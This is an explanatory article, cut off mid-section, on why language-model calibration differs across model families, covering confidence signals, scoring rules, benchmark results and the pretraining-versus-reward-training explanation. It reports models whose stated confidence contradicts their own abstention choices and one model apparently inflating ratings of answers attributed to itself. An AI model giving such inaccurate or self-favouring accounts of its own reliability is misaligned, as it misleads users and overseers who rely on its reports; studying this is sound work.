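# Why calibration differs between AI model families, and which training choices explain it

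## What calibration means for a language model and how it is measured

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). It answers almost any question fluently, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones, so users need an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. The model's confidence, a probability between 0 and 1, provides that estimate. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

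Calibration is familiar from weather forecasts. A 40% chance of rain, as Penn State's *Assessing Forecast Accuracy* explains, means that if the same situation came up ten times, measurable rain would fall at a given spot on four of those days. One dry day therefore can't show whether the forecast was right, so to check a forecaster you have to collect all the 40% days and count how many had rain. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) checked almost 13 million American forecasts this way. It defines forecasts as well calibrated if, for every probability *f* that the forecaster uses, rain follows a fraction *f* of the time, and this definition applies unchanged to language models. Most of the National Weather Service's warm-season forecasts were not well calibrated. Its three-day forecasts gave an average chance of about 16%, but rain came about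 22% of the time.

An earlier study by Bickel and Kim (2008) found that The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90% but poorly calibrated below 30% and above 90%, which they traced to the company's forecasting procedure. A forecaster's stated probabilities can therefore depend on its procedures as well as on its knowledge of the weather.

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together and is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that gets 70% of questions right and always reports 0.7 confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are right.

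### Four places to read a model's confidence

A rain forecast comes with its percentage attached. A language model's answer usually doesn't, and researchers get the number from one of four places.

Token probabilities are the most direct. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and multiplying these along an answer *y* to a question *x* gives the probability of the whole answer:

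$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the product is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. But it measures the probability of one particular wording, so "Paris" and "It is Paris" split the probability of a single answer. Developers of commercial models also often withhold token probabilities.

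Answer-frequency confidence avoids both problems. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 70%. Sampling ten answers takes ten times as much computation as sampling one.

Stated confidence is the probability that a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked how sure it is. It requires only one extra line of output, works on any model, and is the signal ordinary users see. But the model generates this estimate as text, and nothing in that process makes it match the model's token probabilities.

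The last source of evidence about a model's confidence is whether it answers or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer because it does not know. This choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below some threshold for answering, but if the stakes are known, we can calculate where that threshold should be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and abstaining scores 0. Answering with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds two thirds.

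Refusals make this signal harder to interpret, because a model may decline for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models, including some about the exact wording of well-known books. Most refusals on those wording questions concerned copyright. Refusals based on content rules don't indicate how confident a model is, but the benchmark counts every refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence.

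The evidence suggests that the four signals do not all measure the same underlying quantity, so the choice among them matters. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass under the stakes just described. They had decided beforehand that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking. The numbers and the labels correlated at 0.13, the labels and the choices at 0.25, and the numbers and the choices at −0.07.

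Stated confidence was also high, at 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. On 26.8% of those questions, the same model declined to answer when the format allowed it. A model with a 90% chance of being right would gain 0.7 points on average by answering, so the stated confidence and the choice not to answer cannot both reflect one stable probability.

These are small models from a single family, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Bigger ones may well be more consistent, but how much more is unclear. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, describes several studies in which leading open and closed models largely failed to express the uncertainty visible in their own behavior. A model can thus look well calibrated on its token probabilities and badly calibrated on what it tells the user, or the other way round. A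 claim that one model is better calibrated than another therefore means little unless it specifies which signal was measured.

### Scoring the numbers

Whichever signal researchers choose, scoring it takes two inputs per question: the confidence $p_i$, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest score over *N* questions is the signed confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

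$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Because the gap is signed, overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

Expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancelling between groups. It sorts the answers into *B* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence inside each bin without its sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in each:

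$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

The result depends on where the bin edges fall, and papers seldom justify their choice.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The main advantage of the Brier score is that it is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*, so overconfidence and underconfidence both worsen the expected score.

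Three hypothetical models each get 6 of 10 questions right. Model A always gives 90% confidence, and model B always gives 60%. Model C gives 90% on six questions and gets five of them right, and it gives 20% on the other four and gets one right.

| Model | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90% | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B: always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
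| C: 90% or 20% | +0.02 | 0.06 | 0.162 | 0.79 |

Model C's errors partly cancel in the signed gap. The model is slightly overconfident on its 90% answers, which adds 0.04, and slightly underconfident on its 20% answers, which subtracts 0.02, so the signed gap is 0.02. ECE adds the sizes of the two errors, giving 0.06.

B has a better ECE than A, with a perfect score, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers. B lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration,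 just as ECE doesn't measure discrimination. If A gave 99% where it now gives 90%, its AUROC would stay the same.

The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. Forecasters split it into the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, which they call resolution. With 6 right out of 10, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. A has a penalty of 0.09, B has no penalty and no credit, and C has a penalty of 0.004 and a credit of 0.082. Bickel and colleagues describe a weather forecaster like B, who announces the long-run average chance of rain every day and is well calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

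The variance term makes Brier scores hard to compare between tests. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence gets 0.1875, a better score than model B's, although B is right more than twice as often.

How much discrimination a model needs depends on its use, but calibration alone is not enough for a developer who wants few errors and many answers. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) collected published AUROC values for factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining on its least confident answers, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to discard about 28%.

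Real models can also show flat confidence like model B's. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test in which six models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated how many members various bird genera, families and orders have. By ECE alone, gpt-4o, one of the older models tested, was the best calibrated because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy, even though Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 made smaller errors. The author calls the test underpowered, so it is better evidence of how ECE behaves than of how the models compare.

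Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, stated confidence had about half the ECE of answer-frequency confidence (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution and a worse Brier score. The low ECE is somewhat suspect because they converted the five verbal labels to probabilities and seem to have computed the ECE after rescaling those probabilities to fit observed accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, the rescaled values never rose above 50%, and they clustered near the overall accuracy of 28%.

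When two models differ in accuracy, comparing their raw ECE partly measures that difference. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with constant confidence *q* and accuracy *a* has an ECE of |*a* − *q*|. If model A learns enough to get 8 questions out of 10 right instead of 6, but still gives 90% every time, its ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.10. In the paper's comparisons of open models, differences in accuracy correlated with differences in ECE at −0.67. One remedy the paper proposes is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which often reverses the ranking. However, selecting questions by their outcome can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated on the ones that remain.

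### The stages of training

Developers build an assistant in stages, and what they optimize changes from one stage to the next.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of tokens, not the truth of answers. Pretraining produces a base model, and all later training, up to the finished assistant, is called post-training.

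Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the training text is a much smaller set of questions, each paired with the kind of response the developer wants.

Developers next train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model.

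Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on whether its answers are correct rather than on which answers people prefer. The model attempts problems with known solutions, mostly in mathematics and coding, and a program gives each attempt a reward *z* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward ignores the model's confidence unless researchers add a term for it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines one version with such a term, *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence. The subtracted term is the Brier penalty, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence receives a reward of −0.81.

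Not every developer uses all of these stages, and developers also differ in their data, amount of training and mix of rewards. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama or Qwen. A family can include both separate models and different settings of the same model. Among the GPT-5 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, three were the same model at settings that differed only in how much it reasoned before answering, while Mini and Nano were separate, smaller models.

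Developers say little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration scores. The GPT-4 report, published several years earlier, had included one. Outsiders can measure how much the finished model families differ, but it is harder to work out which of these training stages causes the differences.

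## How far model families differ in confidence

Comparisons of finished models use three of the four confidence signals: the choice to answer or abstain, stated confidence, and answer-frequency confidence. All three show large differences between models, but which family is best depends on the signal. On the main test of abstention, Google and Anthropic swapped places within a year.

### Answering or abstaining

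AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, revised or dropped ambiguous ones, and tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

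Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then puts each response into one of four classes. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of responses in those four classes, the two main scores are

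$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers. The index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt doesn't mention this scoring, so each model's threshold for answering comes from its training.

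In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The announcement gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as 28% in one passage and 26% in another, and describes it as less than a third of the rates for GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jackson and colleagues report 26% for Haiku and 81% for GPT-5, which is consistent with that comparison. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus both had rates of 48%, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 51%, and xAI's Grok 4 had 64%.

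Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 because it answered fewer questions, not because its answers were more reliable. It got only 16% of the questions right, against 39% for GPT-5. From these figures, Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, Haiku was right about 42% of the time when it answered, and GPT-5 about 44%.

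The ranking then changed several times. In spring 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 17%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower than for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

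The next month the firm released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. The two lowest rates on its results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), both at maximum effort.

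The questions changed between the two versions, so comparing rates across them is risky. But within each version all models got the same questions, and the order of Google and Anthropic reversed. Most of the change seems to have come from Google's models. Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% in 2025 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 50% in 2026, while Google's flagship models went from around 80% or higher to 11% or lower. Training on the published part of the test is unlikely to explain the differences between models in general. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

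Unlike Haiku in 2025, Gemini 4 Carbon also gave more reliable answers than its rival, Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Opus, with an index of 48, got about 65% right and 17% wrong. So about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 79% of Opus's. Any model that answered only the questions it was most confident about would gain some of that advantage, so these figures can't show whether Carbon is better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

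### Why a hallucination rate is not a calibration error

The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience depends heavily on how confident a model must be before it answers, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Jackson and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of "knowledge calibration", but the hallucination rate doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a 90% chance of being right on 40 questions and a 20% chance on another 60. If it answers only when its confidence is above 50%, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 60. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers plus abstentions, is then 4/64, or about 6%. If it answers everything, its confidence is just as accurate, but it gets 48 right and 52 wrong, and its hallucination rate is 100%.

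In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the results page for the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model that small can answer few of the benchmark's hard questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all of them. GPT-6 Astra had the highest index score on the same page, 44 at high effort, but its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%.

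The index handles such cases better, but Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would still score 0, enough to place fourth among the 36 models they tested. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall ranking of models now counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. A model that declined every question would get full marks for hallucination rate and none for accuracy.

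The term "hallucination rate" also covers more than one measure. OpenAI published its own hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that early versions of the launch post gave Astra's rate as 4.2%, which changed to 2% a few hours later. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. On AA-Omniscience, the rates are 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, so much higher that the two measures can't be on the same scale, although Astra did better than Sol on both.

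### Stated confidence

Asking models to state probabilities is a more direct test of calibration. In one such test, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private questions, 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the full set three times and gave a probability with every answer.

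Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, so Gemini 3.1 models were at both ends of the ranking. Flash-Lite got 55% of the questions right, but its stated confidence was nearly always close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and had little relation to whether the answer was right. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what a calibrated random guesser would score.

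Claude models' Brier scores improved with each release. Opus's score fell from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. Brier scores also depend on accuracy, which rose over the same releases, but higher accuracy can't account for all of the improvement. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%, while the Brier score improved from 0.183 to 0.145.

GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Repeated runs varied by about 0.01, so the last two scores are effectively equal, and the evidence that low effort is worse is only suggestive. The smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano scored 0.131 and 0.133. The paper concludes that larger models are better calibrated within each generation. This holds for the Claude and Gemini models it compares, but the full GPT-5 at low effort did no better than Nano.

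These rankings come from one small set of questions, and results depend heavily on which questions are used. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, however, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B was 90% confident on average and got 38% right, while OpenAI's o3 was 82% confident and got 97% right.

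To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues asked each model to guess when an American of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and to give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability for any guess. With a margin of 1 year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, while the actual figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5%, while the actual figure was 92.0%.

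Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy does. On the same test, a model that scores high can therefore appear underconfident and one that scores low can appear overconfident, even if both adjust their confidence in the same way.

Some models adjusted better than others. On the life-expectancy questions, the five models that the study classes as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six others. Some models may have remembered the life tables. A check of the models' written reasoning found clear use of specific values from the tables in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which also did well, with ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063.

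Those two Claude models were far apart on another question set, HaluEval, where the model rates how likely a ready-made answer is to be correct and the prompt presents that answer as the model's own. About half of the answers are false. Claude Sonnet 3.7's average confidence was 60%, with an ECE of 0.08, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%, with an ECE of 0.45, the worst of all 11 models. Sonnet 4 may have been more inclined to rate an answer as correct because it was attributed to it, which would be a different problem from misjudging its own knowledge.

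The most extreme figure in these comparisons is probably wrong. For Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, four models each answered 6,000 questions from four standard tests and rated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
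| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, where random guessing would score about 25%. A fault in how its answers were extracted for scoring is a more likely cause than ignorance, and would also inflate its ECE. The paper instead interprets Kimi's result as a machine version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people overrate themselves the most.

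The paper also reports an impossibly high standard deviation of 41.0 for Haiku's confidence. Numbers between 0 and 100 with an average of 86 can't have a standard deviation above about 35, so either the table contains an error or some recorded values were off the scale. The paper cites the figure as evidence that Haiku adjusts to difficulty. The same problem affects Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Haiku's lead over the Gemini models also depends on the multiple-choice tests. On TriviaQA, where models produce the answer themselves, the ECEs were 0.43 for Haiku, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

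### Agreement between repeated answers

Confidence measured by answer frequency gives a different picture, especially of large models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers by asking each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

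The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model and the worst calibrated. On GPQA, an average of 89% of its samples agreed on one answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, average agreement was 82%, and the majority answer was right 52% of the time. The ECE was 0.41 for the full model, 0.30 for mini and 0.36 for nano, the smallest model, so calibration didn't simply worsen with size.

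The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. This time the two models were equally accurate. The full model was still more consistent, but the gap in ECE (0.41 against 0.34) was too small to be statistically reliable. Part of the agreement also came from a bias against option D rather than from knowledge. When Ding shuffled the options, both models still chose D only about 15% of the time.

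In a smaller check on Anthropic's models, with 48 questions and 10 samples per question, Claude Opus 4.7 had an ECE of 0.35, worse than the 0.24 of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead found Opus better calibrated than Sonnet at every release. The two studies used different questions, versions of Opus and confidence signals, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

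### Rankings by family

None of the three families that appear in most of these tests consistently performs best. Where there are figures for several models, the table gives the range from best to worst. Lower is better in every row. The upper Claude figure for late 2026 is a hallucination rate of roughly 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, estimated from its accuracy of 68% and index of 46.

| Measure | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
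|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, November 2025 | 26–48% | over 78% (2.5 Pro) | 81% (GPT-5) |
| Hallucination rate, late 2026 | 50–69% | 4–11% | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Brier score, 200 private questions | 0.103–0.251 | 0.103–0.367 | 0.117–0.141 |
| ECE, HaluEval | 0.08–0.45 | 0.11 (both models) | 0.02–0.24 |
| ECE, SAT reading | 0.14–0.22 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.15–0.22 |

Each of the three families has the best model in at least one row. OpenAI's o3 has the best ECE in the HaluEval row, at 0.02. Its ECE of 0.22 in the SAT row is one of the two worst, because it was underconfident on reading questions it nearly always got right.

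The same model can rank first on one measure of confidence and last on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026), a small exploratory test of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best on a task that measured whether confidence was higher on right answers than on wrong ones. It scored worst on a second task, which combined a Brier score with penalties for giving much the same confidence every time. On the second task, Flash gave 100% confidence on eleven of twelve questions and 95% on the other, but got only eight right. The exact ranks mean little with so few questions, but Flash's confidence would have been useful to a user only on the first task.

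The differences within families are as large as those between them. In the Brier row, the best models of the three developers are within 0.014 of each other, while the best and worst Gemini models are 0.264 apart. Some of that spread reflects size, since Flash-Lite is a small model. Size is less likely to explain the 0.37 gap on HaluEval between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, two successive models in the same tier, or the 41-point drop in hallucination rate from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Any explanation based on training therefore has to account for sharp changes between releases as well as differences between developers.

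## The view that pretraining creates calibration and reward-based training breaks it

Confidence can change sharply between two releases from the same developer, so the cause must be something that developers change often. The oldest explanation is that learning to predict text makes a base model calibrated as a side effect, and later training for reward (RLHF, DPO or RLVR) makes it overconfident. This view grew out of two observations from 2022 and 2023, and a mathematical argument and a large test on open models now also support it.

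### The early evidence

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four base models built at Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability each model assigned to each letter. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It was even well calibrated on TruthfulQA, where the questions invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

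Calibration depended heavily on the format of the questions. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues also expected no calibration unless the model saw the options first, because the probability of a free-form answer is split among its possible wordings.

A quick experiment tested assistants that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the same base models. They appeared very miscalibrated, but one adjustment to the sharpness of their probabilities largely fixed this. The miscalibration didn't surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward.

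OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with two plots of GPT-4's calibration on the same subset of MMLU, one from before post-training and one from after. Each plot groups the probabilities that the model gave to options A to D and shows how often the options in each group were correct. Probability and accuracy generally matched before post-training but not after it, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The model hadn't become less knowledgeable, since the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0% on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave to both.

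These plots are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. They cover one model and one test, and OpenAI gave few details of the post-training, so they can't show which part of it worsened calibration. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprinted the plots but warned that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration of the text a model generates.

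### Why predicting text should produce calibration

The case of free-form answers is the subject of work at Apple by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Their solution to the problem of many wordings is to group a model's possible answers by meaning. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer *z* to question *x*, and $B_x(z)$ is the meaning of that answer, then the model's confidence is the total probability of its most likely meaning, $k^*$:

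$$c(x) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k^*} p(z \mid x)$$

Answer-frequency confidence is an estimate of this quantity from a limited number of samples.

The argument starts from the pretraining loss, cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a large set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If we score only whether the top answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could do this without learning any new facts, by reducing the probability of its top answer, across all wordings, whenever that probability is 70%.

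The same holds for any gap between confidence and accuracy. Take questions on which the model has confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by $e^t$, and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss then changes by

$$\Delta L(t) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{t}) - a\,t$$

At *t* = 0 the slope of this curve is *c* − *a*, the signed confidence gap. Making *t* slightly negative therefore lowers the loss of an overconfident model, and making it slightly positive lowers the loss of an underconfident one. The loss is lowest where confidence equals accuracy, at *t* = −0.44 in the example.

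Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They rescale the probability of all text that a model rates above a certain threshold, and show that the slope of the loss equals the difference between how often such text appears in the model's output and how often it appears in the training data. Their version checks calibration at only one threshold, so it is a weaker property than a low ECE. They also show that a base model calibrated in this sense must sometimes generate false statements about facts without a learnable pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people.

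Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result. Let *τ* be any rule that assigns an adjustment between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. Applying the rule to the model gives

$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\tau(c(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}[B_x(z)=k^*]\bigr)$$

where the bracket is 1 for answers with the top meaning and 0 for all others. With *y* as the reference answer in the data, the theorem states that

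$$\Pr\bigl[B_x(y)=k^* \mid c(x)\bigr] = c(x) \iff \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p(y \mid x)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln p_\tau(y \mid x)\bigr]\ \text{ for every } \tau$$

A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its loss. A second version of the theorem extends this to imperfect models, which are close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments would barely lower their loss.

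This equivalence is proved, but it doesn't show that pretraining finds the adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds any adjustment that is easy to learn, because long training to lower the loss shouldn't miss such easy improvements. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports this assumption. If small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then after minimizing the loss over somewhat larger networks, those adjustments can reduce it by almost nothing more.

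It also remains to show which adjustments are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting before its answer exists. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the model has a 70% probability of ending up with Canberra and 30% with Sydney. To bring Canberra down to 60%, it must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{t}$$

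and rescale, where *g* is the probability that an answer continuing with that token will end up as Canberra. If the first word is "Canberra", *g* is 1, and the probability of that word falls by a seventh. If the first word is "Sydney", *g* is 0, and its probability rises by a third. A first word such as "The" leaves the answer open, with *g* still at 0.7, so its probability stays the same.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model can make this correction if the model already has *g* available at every step. This shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that it is easy to learn, so this link is also partly conjecture.

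Together, the steps predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it doesn't know which answer is correct. The questions must also resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on that test, but their result isn't conclusive because their models could see the answer options.

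### Why training for reward gives no such guarantee

Reward-based training has a different objective. In the usual form of RLHF, the developer trains a model *π* to earn a high reward *r* without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this stage:

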